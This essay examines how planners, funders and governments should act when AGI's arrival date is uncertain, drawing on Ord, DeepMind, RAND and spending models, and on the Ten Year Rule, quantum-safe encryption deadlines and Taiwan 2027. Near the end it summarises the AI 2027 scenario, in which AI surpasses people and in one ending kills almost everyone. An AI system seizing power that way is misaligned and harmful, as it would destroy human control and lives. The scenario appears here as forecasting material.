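Ord starts from the fact that well-informed people disagree. To hold a narrow range of dates, a forecaster must think it very unlikely that the people who disagree with her see the matter more clearly than she does. If they are her equals in knowledge and judgement, Ord says, they will see it more clearly half the time. They also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence. If one expert is certain of 2028, another is certain of 2040, and she can't tell which expert is better, she should give each date a 50% probability.

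Ord's other reason is that many of the experts are very unsure themselves. He cites a 2023 Epoch AI collection of forecasts in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Even Kokotajlo, who expects AGI soon, allows for dates after 2050.

A planner who averages forecasts of different events will get a distribution that is too wide. Ord suggests that a reasonable option is to combine the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, who all answered the same question.

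Ord thinks it would clearly be a mistake to act as if AGI will arrive in the next presidential term just because that term is the most likely one on Kokotajlo's distribution. A planner who did this would ignore 65% of the probability. If AGI came in the current term (28%), she would not be ready. If it came after the next term (37%), she would have passed up slower work that could have achieved more.

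A late arrival also changes the conditions that the work must prepare for. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote, so the AI of 2035 may be based on something nobody uses today. A financial bubble may have burst and ruined the companies now in the lead. American restrictions on chip exports will have given China 13 years to build its own chip industry, and China may have invaded Taiwan, where the West gets most of its advanced chips. Unemployment may be above 10%, and voters may be demanding laws that no politician would propose now. People who warned about AI may have lost their credibility after so many years without the changes they expected.

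Ord therefore advises people to spend less time following the daily news about AI, avoid statements that will discredit them if AGI is late, and be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever runs today's companies and governments. Even if the foundation head expected AGI in 2028, she would lose little by following most of this advice. The exception is perhaps the last part, since a grantee who needs one company's cooperation next year may have to compromise.

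Finally, Ord argues that slow projects can grow to many times their original size. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Ord had planned to give away much of his own income over his career. By 2026 more than 10,000 people had joined, and he thinks this multiplied his impact thousands of times. Similarly, when Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show that slow projects can have very large effects, but Ord chose them because they succeeded, and he doesn't count the organisations and fields that never grew.

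### Does the book keep 80% of its value?

Ord's figure of 80% for a new book comes from his 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within the five years the book needs. It is correct if a good book would be equally valuable whenever AI arrived. If work has more leverage when AI comes early, the book misses the cases that matter most. Let L be the value of a result if AI arrives within five years, divided by its value if AI arrives later. The book then keeps this share of its value:

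0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × L)

The last column of the table shows how much better the book must be than immediate work, before allowing for timing, to be the better choice.

| L | Share of its value the book keeps | How many times better it must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 57% | 1.75 |
| 8 | 33% | 3 |

Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He reasons that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. His guess could hold if L were 3, because a book twice as good as the alternative would still be the better choice, but it would be doubtful if L were 8.

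Ord knows that the 80% figure doesn't include the extra value of working while the field is neglected. In August 2026 he told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that work on short timelines has advantages because it is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio.

But L could also be below 1. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives examples in both directions. Detailed plans for reducing risk with today's techniques look most valuable if AGI comes soon. A strong AI safety community in China looks more valuable if AGI comes late, because building one takes a long time and China's attitude is more likely to matter by then. Delaying such work can reduce its value, so even a project for the 2030s may have to start now. Forethought calls the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*,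 a rough note and says it is less confident than usual in the conclusions.

The forecast matters as much as L. On Kokotajlo's numbers, a book begun in autumn 2026 has the same 37% to 50% chance of being in time as the five-year doctoral programme, so it keeps only that share of its value even if L is 1. Ord's figure is a good answer to people who say there is no time for slow work, but both numbers in it are his, and a planner should replace them with her own.

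### Plans that are useful at many dates

One way to plan without a date is to have something useful ready at every stage. Computer scientists call an algorithm "anytime" if they can stop it at any moment and still get a usable answer. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to Google DeepMind's safety research in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive, but find it plausible that it will arrive by 2030. They therefore want safety measures the company could put in place quickly if it had to, and they concentrate on measures that fit easily into how it now trains models.

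Some other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but Shah and colleagues say it is unclear whether these will be ready in time. The methods they prefer are ready sooner but have "rough edges". If AGI comes in 2040, DeepMind may wish it had worked more on the approaches with stronger guarantees. Their strategy also depends on AI improving without sudden large jumps as developers add computing power and research effort, because the researchers plan to test their methods on each generation of models and prepare only for the next few.

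The foundation head could have her trainees join working safety teams after six months. An arrival in 2028 would then no longer make the whole programme worthless, though the 2029 graduates might be slightly weaker.

Another way is to invest in what is useful in most scenarios. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers directed, checked and revised. Their examples for governments include technical experts, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress and forums where countries can coordinate. They contrast these with policies that make sense only if AGI arrives at certain dates. For example, a government that waits to see what happens to jobs is assuming that AGI is some way off.

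Sarma and colleagues treat timing differently in each policy area. They want security policy to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability does far more harm than testing for it too soon. Research and training should continue at a steady pace, since stopping and restarting with every new forecast is expensive. Help for workers can respond to visible effects on employment, but governments need years to pass the laws and set up the programmes, so they have to start that work early.

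The report admits that many of these preparations would not be ready under the shortest timelines. This is a serious limit, because "useful in most scenarios" then excludes the scenario that worries people most. For a foundation whose graduates finish in autumn 2029, whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 determines if the programme is worth funding. The report says this difference matters little operationally, which may be true for a government that needs ten years to build an institution.

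Some campaigners for a pause in AI development take a stronger line. If small changes in a forecast keep changing someone's plans, they argue, she has chosen too fragile a plan and should find one that works at many dates. They have seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which turned out to be worse. These people had treated a project as worthless unless it was finished by the median date, when they should have counted the good it did in every year before AGI:

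expected value = sum over years of (benefit in that year × chance that AGI has not yet arrived)

For example, suppose a slow project would produce benefits of 1, 2, 4 and 4 in the years 2027 to 2030. A quick project that takes half a year to find would produce 1.25 in 2027 and 2.5 in each later year. If AGI were certain to arrive at the end of 2028, the quick project would produce more by then, 3.75 against 3. Now suppose the chances that AGI has not yet arrived in those four years are 90%, 73%, 60% and 50%, roughly in line with Kokotajlo's distribution. The slow project then has the higher expected benefit, 6.8 against 5.7, not counting anything after 2030.

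A plan that never changes isn't necessarily a good one, even though the campaigners are right about the arithmetic. Political agreement to pause AI also takes time to win, so a campaign that would succeed in 2033 would be too late if AGI comes in 2030.

### Comparing plans without probabilities

All the calculations so far need probabilities, and the foundation head may not trust hers. In that case she can use robust decision making, in which analysts run each plan through many possible futures, find the ones where it does badly, revise it and compare the plans again. They often measure a plan by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best plan for the future that happens. These are the regrets in the worked example.

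| Plan | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2033 | AGI in 2038 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Medium | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Long | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The mixed plan has the smallest worst-case regret, so she could choose it without deciding how likely each date is. This is reassuring when she and her board can't agree on the odds.

However, a single extreme payoff can determine the result. If the long plan were worth 24 instead of 14 in 2038, the mixed plan's largest regret would rise to 16 and the long plan's would stay at 10. The rule would then select the long plan even if 2038 had only a 1% chance, because it doesn't use probabilities. She should use the rule to find plans worth considering, then check them with at least rough probabilities.

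A compromise is to keep the probabilities but shift them toward caution. *Certainty equivalence and model uncertainty* shows that when the certainty-equivalence conditions hold, someone who distrusts her forecasting model can get a robust policy by forecasting with a deliberately distorted version of it. Bratman's builder did something similar when he assumed that every contractor would charge the top of the range.

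### How fast should a funder spend?

A single date is also a poor guide for funders deciding how much to spend this year and how much to save. If the foundation head were sure of 2028, she would spend everything before then, but if she were sure of 2045, she might invest most of the money for years.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model that uses the whole arrival distribution. It has one funder, who controls all the money meant for AI safety and wants to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. A simplified version of it has three equations:

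dM/dt = rM − x

dR/dt = x^η

U = ∫ p(t) / (1 + e^(−l(R(t) − R₀))) dt

M is the funder's money, which grows at rate r and shrinks by x, the amount spent each year. R is the stock of safety research, and spending adds to it with diminishing returns because η is less than 1. Cook's guess for η was 0.3, so doubling the year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. The last equation multiplies the probability p(t) that AGI arrives at time t by the chance of success given the research done by then, and sums the results over all dates.

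The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. It barely rises with the first research, climbs steeply around R₀, which is larger for harder problems, and then levels off. The full model adds spending on influence over AI developers, which loses half its value in about 2.8 years, and a yearly discount for other catastrophes that could make the work useless. It also includes a "fire alarm", a short period in which the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive and can spend quickly.

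These are the approximate shares of its capital that the funder should spend each year up to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3% a year. Compared with spending a constant 4%, the best schedule improved their model's score by 39% when the problem was of medium difficulty and the median date was 2030. When the problem was hard and the median was 2050, the improvement was less than 2%. The paper gives somewhat different figures for the hard problem elsewhere, including 6.5% for a 2050 median, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

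The bottom row has the widest range because of the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard and AGI is near, the funder must spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve at all. If AGI is probably decades away, the funder can save until it has enough money to reach it.

In the model, a warning that AGI was near also raised the score. The score rose by 36% if the funder could spend 10% of its money in the six months before AGI, and by 56% if it could spend 20% over the year before. Perhaps surprisingly, the possibility of a warning also made it best to spend faster before any warning came.

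In the discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, someone noted that the model's heaviest spending always began after the most likely arrival date of AGI. One reader found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. It need not, because waiting can still be worthwhile after that date if the funder's money is growing faster than the chance of AGI is falling. Someone who planned only for the most likely date would miss this schedule because their plan would end there.

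There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The model assumes the funder can't delay AGI, and it handles research by outsiders poorly, which the paper describes as its biggest weakness. The paper also assumed about $4 billion for AI safety, based on a total of $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement. $17 billion of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the next month. In the paper's test, halving the money reduced the score from 0.317 to 0.219, and a much poorer funder should spend at a lower rate.

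The best spending rate is much lower in another model, described in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* It never exceeds 5% a year, even when AGI is likely to come early. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, which uses the same model, donors should invest everything while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, spend about 3% a year once the median date is within a few decades, and slow down if that date passes without AGI. Leftover money has value in this model because it can go to other good causes, whereas Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about AGI going well. This difference probably explains part of the gap, and it means a funder's plans for leftover money can affect the rate as much as the forecast does.

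Both models recommend a spending rate that changes over time, with faster spending as AGI gets closer. The foundation head can use this advice without trusting either model's figures.

### The costs of planning for every date

Planning for a whole distribution takes work. Birge's earlier paper notes that allowing for chance often makes a problem far larger. If the foundation reviews its plan every year for five years, and each year could bring one of three kinds of news, it has 243 possible histories to prepare for. In the worked example, planning on 2033 loses 1.3 out of a possible 6.9, or about a fifth. If finding the mixed plan would take staff time worth more than that, the foundation should plan on 2033. It would take less work to find the best plan for each of three dates, add one or two mixtures and compare them all, and this would have found the mixed plan.

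A wide range of dates can also become an excuse for inaction. Ord expects many government ministers who hear that AGI might come in two years or twenty-five to believe whichever date they prefer. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because it might not. He also warns against waiting until the date is clearer, since he thinks it will stay unclear until AGI is almost here, when only crude responses will be possible. A single near date doesn't give people this excuse, which is an advantage in a government office. But a planner can get much the same effect by stating a percentile date, such as "a 20% chance by 2031", along with what must be ready by then.

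One commenter on Ord's essay, which was posted on a discussion forum on Forethought's behalf, thought his broad estimate was a mistake and that he should have narrowed it to something like Lifland's. The commenter also struggled to see what a broad distribution changes, because the goal is to prevent unsafe superintelligence whenever it might arrive. Even if the goal stays the same, a broad distribution changes the best way to spend a budget on it, as the sprint and the long plan show.

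Spreading money across dates can also leave every project too small. A research field may need enough people for a conference and a journal before it attracts anyone else, and a sprint may need a full team. If half the money buys much less than half the benefit, the mixed plan's 7, 6 and 8 could easily become 3, 2 and 4. In that case, she should choose one plan and fund it properly. Similarly, small amounts of research achieve almost nothing at the lower end of the S-shaped curve in Cook and Corlouer's model.

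Ord's advice is mainly about everyone's work combined, so each organisation need not prepare for every date. One can specialise in 2028 while another founds a field for the late 2030s. This works only if they know what the others are doing, which is hard to find out. If the foundation head finds six funders already paying for work aimed at 2028 and none preparing for 2038, she will probably do more good by planning on 2038 alone than by dividing her own budget the way she would want the whole field's money divided.

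## What happened when governments planned on a date?

Experiments on deadlines last a few weeks, but governments have planned on one date for years at a time. Of the three cases here, only Britain's has ended. From 1919, Britain assumed it would fight no great war for ten years. Germany's information security office assumes that a quantum computer able to break today's encryption will exist in the early 2030s. In the United States, much of the planning for a war over Taiwan has centred on 2027.

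### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In the summer of 1919 nobody could know when Britain would next fight a great war. The near future looked safe because Germany had been defeated and Russia was in the middle of a revolution. The army, navy and air force still had to estimate their spending for the coming year, which depended on what they were preparing for. In August the Cabinet told them to assume that Britain and its empire would fight no great war in the next ten years. The purpose, according to *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939* (Peden, 2009), was to help the chancellor of the exchequer, the finance minister, make the cuts he needed to balance his budget.

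The prime minister, David Lloyd George, openly told Parliament that the government had to pay pensions and the interest on its debts, and that only armaments offered room for large savings (Engelsberg Ideas, *The fourth arm of defence*). To support the forecast, he reminded members that the Duke of Wellington had advised the government to cut its army after the Napoleonic Wars, and that Britain then stayed out of big European wars for forty years (Hansard, 1919). One precedent is weak support for a ten-year forecast, but the Cabinet needed a figure for the budget more than a good forecast.

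The Treasury then set a target of £135 million for defence in a "normal year". *UK Defence News, 1920-1938* (Crafts, 2012) reconstructs what the government spent from reports in *The Economist*.

| Financial year | Defence spending (£ million) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1920/21 | About 290 | The forces overspend their budget |
| 1921/22 | 189.5 | A committee of businessmen looks for savings |
| 1922/23 | 111.0 | The committee's cuts take effect |
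| 1925/26 | 119.4 | The Cabinet adopts the Treasury's reading of the rule |
| 1928/29 | 113.5 | The rule starts to renew itself |
| 1932/33 | 103.0 | First year after the rule ends |
| 1935/36 | 136.9 | Rearmament gathers pace |
| 1938/39 | 382.5 | Last full year before the war |

At first the departments disagreed about what the ten years meant. The Treasury took them as a reason to spend little. In 1923 the navy and the air force argued that if a great war was possible from 1929, they had to be fully ready for one by then. The Cabinet's wording allowed both readings, because assuming there would be no war before 1929 did not settle what the country should have ready in 1930. The navy and the air force persuaded the government to approve 52 air squadrons and 30 cruisers. The historian John Ferris, whose work Crafts draws on, considers this the greatest rearmament programme between the wars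 before 1936. The next government let only part of it begin.

Nobody had decided whether the end date would move. In February 1924, nearly halfway through the ten years, a member of Parliament asked whether the new government endorsed the rule. The prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, replied that the government had not had occasion "specifically to revise" the instruction (Hansard, 1924).

Winston Churchill had supported the rule as war secretary in 1919. By 1928 he was chancellor, and he pressed for a version that would not expire. The new wording, recorded in the minutes of the British Cabinet (1928), came from the Committee of Imperial Defence, a body of ministers and military advisers. The forces were to assume that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years", so the ten-year period restarted every day. If a naval base takes eight years to build and the earliest possible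 war is always ten years away, the navy can always wait another two years to start, so it never has to build the base.

The committee added safeguards. It would review the assumption every year, no later than June, before the forces drew up their estimates, and its secretary had to remind the prime minister about the review. Between reviews, any department that thought circumstances had changed had a duty to ask for another. In 1931 MacDonald, back in office, wanted to drop the rule, but his foreign secretary resisted and it survived. Japan had by then invaded Manchuria or was about to, and early in 1932 its forces attacked Shanghai. The Cabinet cancelled the rule that March but warned the forces that the country's finances still did not allow them to spend freely.

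The rule was a more accurate prediction than its reputation suggests. Britain went to war on 3 September 1939, so every ten-year assumption made up to September 1929 came true. Only those made in the rule's last two and a half years were false. But preparing for a great war took years, and the forces had fallen behind while the assumption was still correct. NOMISYRRUC, a member of an internet forum, reproduces a page from the official history containing a 1931 assessment by the head of the army. In the first three months of a war, the country could mobilise two infantry divisions and two cavalry brigades. In 1914 it had mobilised six infantry divisions and a cavalry division in three weeks.

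The chapter *Retrenchment and Air Defence*, in another volume of official history, calls the rule "worse than useless as a long-term basis for strategic planning" because it assumed the answer to the question planners had to ask. The chapter's example is the guns defending Britain's ports. Successive governments postponed modernising them until the accumulated cost was so high that they had to postpone the work again.

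### Did the rule cause the cuts?

Historians used to treat the rule as the Treasury's main means of limiting military spending throughout the period. Ferris challenged this in the 1980s, arguing that the Treasury could not impose its view until the mid-1920s, and the spending figures support him. Spending fell most steeply in the years up to 1922/23, before the Cabinet had settled what the rule meant. Debt and the committee's search for savings explain much of that fall, along with falling prices and a naval treaty that meant Britain did not have to build new battleships. Spending then stayed roughly level for a decade.

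Spending was at its lowest in the table the year after the Cabinet cancelled the rule, which suggests that the rule had not been holding it down by itself. Prices were falling, so the forces could buy more with each pound than in 1922, but even after adjusting for this, Crafts finds slightly less spending in 1932/33 than in the year before. Regardless of the rule, the Treasury was short of money and most voters did not want to pay for weapons.

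Prospect's *Myths of appeasement* (2006) goes further and denies that Britain was disarmed at all. It argues that real spending hardly changed between 1924 and 1934, that Britain spent more on defence in the 1920s than any other country, and that the navy was still roughly equal to the American one in 1935. But it concedes that the army was weak. Britain could have kept total spending steady while seriously neglecting whatever had the fewest defenders in the Cabinet, which seems to have been the army and the coastal guns.

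The rule probably did more to prevent spending increases than to cause cuts. Ferris's account implies that the programmes approved in 1923 would have added about £35 million a year from 1926/27 if later governments had carried them out in full. Once the Cabinet had accepted the Treasury's reading of the rule, anyone who wanted that money first had to argue against official policy. In *Grand Strategy*, the official history of rearmament, Gibbs blames the unfinished programmes on the rule, the hopeful foreign policy that made it acceptable and the shortage of money, without estimating how much each contributed.

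The British also planned on a second, much less famous date. Peden notes that from 1934 the heads of the forces planned to be ready for war by 1939. In July 1935 the Cabinet told its advisers to recommend programmes that would bring each force as close to readiness as practicable by the end of the 1938/39 financial year. According to Gibbs, this was when ministers stopped trying to complete the plans of the 1920s and asked what the country now needed. Spending almost trebled in three years, and war came five months after the target date.

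### Encryption that quantum computers cannot break

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them. No such machine is publicly known to exist, and physicists disagree about when one will be built. Organisations can switch to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. Replacing the encryption in every system takes years, however.

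Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) plans on the early 2030s. In *Post Quantum Policy and Roadmap of the BSI*, Ehlen (2023) labelled this date more clearly than most planning dates are, presenting it as a working hypothesis and adding that it was "not a prediction but rather a guideline for conservative risk assessment".

BSI also funds a forecasting study, which physicists first produced in 2018 and have updated since. Mattsson (2023), in *BSI Status of quantum computer development*, summarised that year's edition as forecasting that the machine would take at least one decade and more likely two. According to Nagler (2025), the January 2025 edition described the machine as likely within 16 years, and possible within ten if certain new developments worked out. The forecast date was therefore about 2041, while BSI's planning date was around 2032. The gap is intentional,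 since BSI thinks replacing encryption too late is worse than replacing it too early.

The study's wording still caused confusion. In a mailing-list discussion titled *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"*, someone speaking for the study explained that its "conservative" estimate of 16 years was conservative from a physicist's point of view, meaning that it leaned towards a late date for the machine. A cautious security officer would plan for an early date, so anyone who took 16 years as the cautious figure for security would have read "conservative" in the opposite sense to the one intended.

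### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for when an organisation must start replacing its encryption. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the number of years the replacement takes, and z the number of years until the machine exists. It should act now if

x + y > z

A thief can copy encrypted data today and store them until a machine can decrypt them. If data must stay secret for x years and replacing the encryption takes y years, the last data sent under the old encryption must stay secret until x + y years from now. If the machine arrives before then, the thief can read some data that should still be secret. MyBusinessFuture reports that Germany's domestic intelligence agency has confirmed that states already collect encrypted traffic on a large scale.

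The table applies the test from the end of 2026, with five years for the replacement in each case. The secrecy periods are invented.

| Data | Years of secrecy (x) | x + y | Machine in 2032 (z = 6) | Machine in 2040 (z = 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A login code that expires at once | 0 | 5 | 1 year to spare | 9 years to spare |
| The foundation's unpublished research | 5 | 10 | 4 years late | 4 years to spare |
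| A patient's health records | 30 | 35 | 29 years late | 21 years late |

The choice between 2032 and 2040 changes the decision only for the research. The hospital should act now on either date, though it may be too late to protect some of what it has already sent, because a faster replacement wouldn't secure copies that have already been stolen. The login codes can wait on either date, but not for long if the date is 2032. For the research, a machine in 2032 would expose whatever the foundation sends between the end of 2027 and the end of 2031, even if the foundation starts today, but starting now would avoid adding a fifth year.

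Mosca's test is the latest-start rule with the time data must stay secret added to the lead time. The foundation head could therefore use a percentile date to set z, the number of years until a quantum computer can break current encryption.

### Deadlines for replacing encryption

Working from the hypothesis, BSI and its partners in other European countries recommended in a joint statement protecting the most sensitive uses as soon as possible, and by the end of 2030 at the latest. The European Union's *Roadmap on postquantum cryptography* (2025) bases its timeline partly on BSI's assessment.

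In November 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the US government's encryption standards, proposed a draft schedule for phasing out today's methods. According to FBK, an Italian research institute, shorter keys, including RSA keys under 3,072 bits, would be "deprecated" by 2030, and the methods would be disallowed at any key length by 2035.

In February 2026 BSI announced a date for a larger group of users. Its updated guideline advises organisations to stop relying only on the old methods for agreeing encryption keys by the end of 2031, or 2030 where data need very high protection, according to Particle.news' *Germany's BSI Sets 2031 Deadline to End Sole Use of RSA*. The target for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, is the mid-2030s. The guideline isn't binding, but suppliers may follow it because it covers the protocols that most secure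 internet connections use.

The later date for signatures follows from Mosca's test. BSI explains that a signature usually needs to be secure only for a short time, so a thief gains little by storing one to attack with a future quantum computer. Signature keys that stay valid for many years are an exception. BSI thus derived different deadlines from one hypothesis, much as the foundation head did for her security upgrade and her clinics.

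If the quantum computer arrives in 2045, organisations that met the 2031 deadline will have paid for the change sooner than they needed to. But the European Union describes many of the steps as "no-regret" moves, because listing where an organisation uses encryption and making that encryption easier to replace will improve security even if no quantum computer appears. BSI also recommends running the new methods alongside the old ones where possible, because researchers have studied the new methods for less time. An organisation that uses both is still protected if one of them has a flaw.

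### Taiwan and the year 2027

China claims Taiwan and has threatened to take it by force, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether or when it would try. American planners focused on 2027, the centenary of China's military, the People's Liberation Army. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who then led US forces in the region, told senators that the threat could become real within six years. Fox News traces the phrase "Davidson window" to his warning.

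In February 2023, CIA director William Burns said that President Xi Jinping had instructed China's forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year. The instruction sets a target for readiness, so it gives foreign planners some evidence about when China could attack but less about when it will.

People kept turning the target into a forecast, however carefully officials worded it. According to GDN Online, the Pentagon assessed in late 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027. Inquirer's *Intel report* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reported that US defence officials had flagged 2027 the previous year as "a possible timeline for an attack". Both reports covered the same news in March 2026, but the first described a capability China was seeking and the second described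 a possible attack. TaiwanPlus' *China Has No Plans To Invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) quotes the defence analyst Bryce Barros, who blamed the emphasis on 2027 on people confusing capability with intent.

The 2027 date affected what governments did. OODA Loop's *China Isn't Planning to Invade Taiwan in 2027, U.S. Concludes* (2026) reports that the approaching deadline created urgency in Washington and Taipei, and that both refined their strategies and invested in weapons. It doesn't estimate how much they would have spent without a date. China was building up its forces throughout this period, so both governments had other reasons to spend.

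In March, the US intelligence agencies published their annual threat assessment, which concluded that Beijing was not planning a 2027 invasion and had set itself no deadline for unification (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Intelligence*). They said Chinese officials recognise that landing an army on Taiwan would be extremely difficult and could well fail. They also found "steady but uneven" progress in China's ability to take the island. These findings do not contradict what Burns said or the Pentagon's view from a few months before, because China can prepare to be able to win by 2027 without planning to attack then.

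Some readers then made the opposite mistake and treated a judgement about current plans as one about probability, as the Washington Examiner did in *China pursuing nonviolent unification with Taiwan, unlikely to invade in 2027* (2026). A government with no plan in March 2026 could still make one by the end of 2027, particularly in an unexpected crisis. The Washington Times (2026) reports that several China experts think the assessment itself is wrong. Outsiders can't easily settle these disagreements about plans, and the agencies may hold evidence that neither side can quote.

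If 2027 passes without an invasion, those who planned around that year can say that the new weapons deterred China, and their critics can say that China never intended to attack. Both explanations would fit the outcome. An invasion in 2029 would be awkward for both groups, because the forces would have been ready on time and the preparations would still have been needed, but two years after the date that prompted them.

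### Who paid for a wrong date?

| | Ten Year Rule | Quantum-safe encryption | Taiwan in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses most if the event comes sooner than planned | The forces and the public in wartime | People whose stored data a thief can read | People in Taiwan and the forces defending it |
| Who loses most if it comes later | Almost nobody | Organisations that paid for an early change | Taxpayers, and whatever else the money could have bought |
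| Whether anyone can test the date | Easily for 1929, hardly at all after 1928 | Only if the machine's owner reveals it | An invasion is obvious, but readiness is not |
| How often officials review it | Yearly from 1928, on paper | Updates to the study, including 2023 and 2025 | Yearly intelligence assessments |

In Britain, the Treasury had the most influence over the date and also gained from it. It saw the savings in every budget, while the harm from weak forces would fall on other people later. BSI is in nearly the opposite position, because it is responsible for its country's security but doesn't pay for most of the work its deadlines require. Officials warning about Taiwan may also win larger budgets when the threat looks near. These incentives don't make any of their dates wrong, but they are a reason to ask for the forecast and the harm from each error separately. Of the three, only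 BSI has published a planning date next to a later forecast, so outsiders can see how much caution it has added.

The dates also differ in whether events could prove them wrong. While the Ten Year Rule had a fixed end in 1929, anyone could test it by waiting. After 1928 ministers renewed the assumption each day, so each one could be tested only ten years later, by which time they would have made thousands more. A participant in the mailing-list discussion pointed out that a government could build a code-breaking machine that was never good enough to sell, and it would have good reason to keep the machine secret. BSI could therefore reach 2035 without knowing whether its hypothesis had failed, though it can at least check whether organisations have changed their encryption.

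A review procedure did not guarantee that anyone would act on it. The Ten Year Rule had the most detailed procedure of the three, with a deadline, a named official to give the reminder and a right for others to object. But the Cabinet did not specify an event that would end the assumption. Its minute referred only to a change in "circumstances", and the ministers who had to judge whether circumstances had changed would also have to find the money if they dropped the rule. They kept it until after Japan had invaded Manchuria and attacked Shanghai. Spending began to rise in 1933/34, but the large increases came only with the air programme of July 1934 and the budget for 1935/36.

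### How much can three cases show?

People remember the Ten Year Rule because a great war followed it. If that war had come in 1960, the rule might now be forgotten or an obscure example of sensible budgeting. If a hundred government offices each planned on a date, and ninety of the dates passed unnoticed while ten ended in disaster, historians would write about the ten, and their readers could easily conclude that planning on a date always fails. The bias can also run the other way, because officials like to recall dates that made them look wise.

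A planning date can easily be overlooked, even when it proves correct. British ministers spent hundreds of millions of pounds preparing the forces for war in 1939, and war came that year. Yet the date has no famous name, and a list of well-known planning dates would probably omit it. Its success also does not prove that planning on a date works, because Britain may have chosen the right year partly by luck.

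The other two cases can't yet supply the missing evidence, because nobody knows when the quantum computer will exist or whether China will attack. All three cases also concern security, where being late can be catastrophic and officials keep much of the evidence secret. They therefore offer little guidance on dates for pensions, harbours or the training of doctors.

A fairer test would start with the plans and then look for the outcomes. A researcher could take every budget that one government passed in 1990, for example, list each assumption about when something would happen, and check whether each one proved right, including those forgotten by 1995. Many assumptions would be hard to recover, because officials often record what they decided to buy but not the expected date that made it seem necessary.

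## What happened to AI plans built around 2027?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagined month by month how AI might come to surpass people. Eli Lifland, a co-author, went through the plot on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. By early 2027, a fictional company's AI can do nearly all of the company's programming. China steals a copy, and within about a year AI is far better than the best people at every intellectual task. In one ending, the company slows down for a few months and people keep control, with a good deal of luck. In the other, the company races on and AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

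AI 2027 states that it aims for predictive accuracy and is not a recommendation. But it had to commit to one year, as a planner does, and was stuck with that year when the forecasts behind it changed.

### How the story got its year

Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast. Lifland's own median was then 2038, according to AI Futures Project's history of their forecasts, so he was writing in detail about a date eleven years before his own median.

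In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. He credited an argument that Lifland and the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic were developing. Their argument adds to the forecast the time AI would need to get from high test scores to real programming work.

Lifland wrote in an online reply to a critic that 2027 seemed about as justified as 2028, so avoiding a rewrite was not the only reason for keeping the story's date. Each author's most likely year for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder described earlier, was roughly 2027. Each gave it at least a 20% chance of existing by the end of that year, and Kokotajlo gave it nearly 50%.

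A step-by-step story also tends to follow an odd path, because its writer has to decide what happens each month. Lifland gave the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome never includes it, even though there is a 67% chance that it happens at least once over three years. The writer leaves out unlikely delays for the same reason, so AGI arrives earlier in the story than the writer expects.

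Publicity may have played a small part in the choice. One co-author recalled giving some weight to telling people that things could change very soon, but wasn't sure this affected the decision. How well the title would spread was not explicitly considered.

### A warning that expires too soon

Lifland was answering a critic who thought the title was a serious mistake. The critic argued that the project was presumably meant to warn people, but that on its authors' own forecasts the warning would probably be "falsified immediately before it is needed". If superhuman coders arrived in 2029, people would already have spent a year or more saying the authors had been wrong. The critic accepted that a precise story attracts attention and motivates people, but saw no reason to tell only one when its authors didn't think it especially likely.

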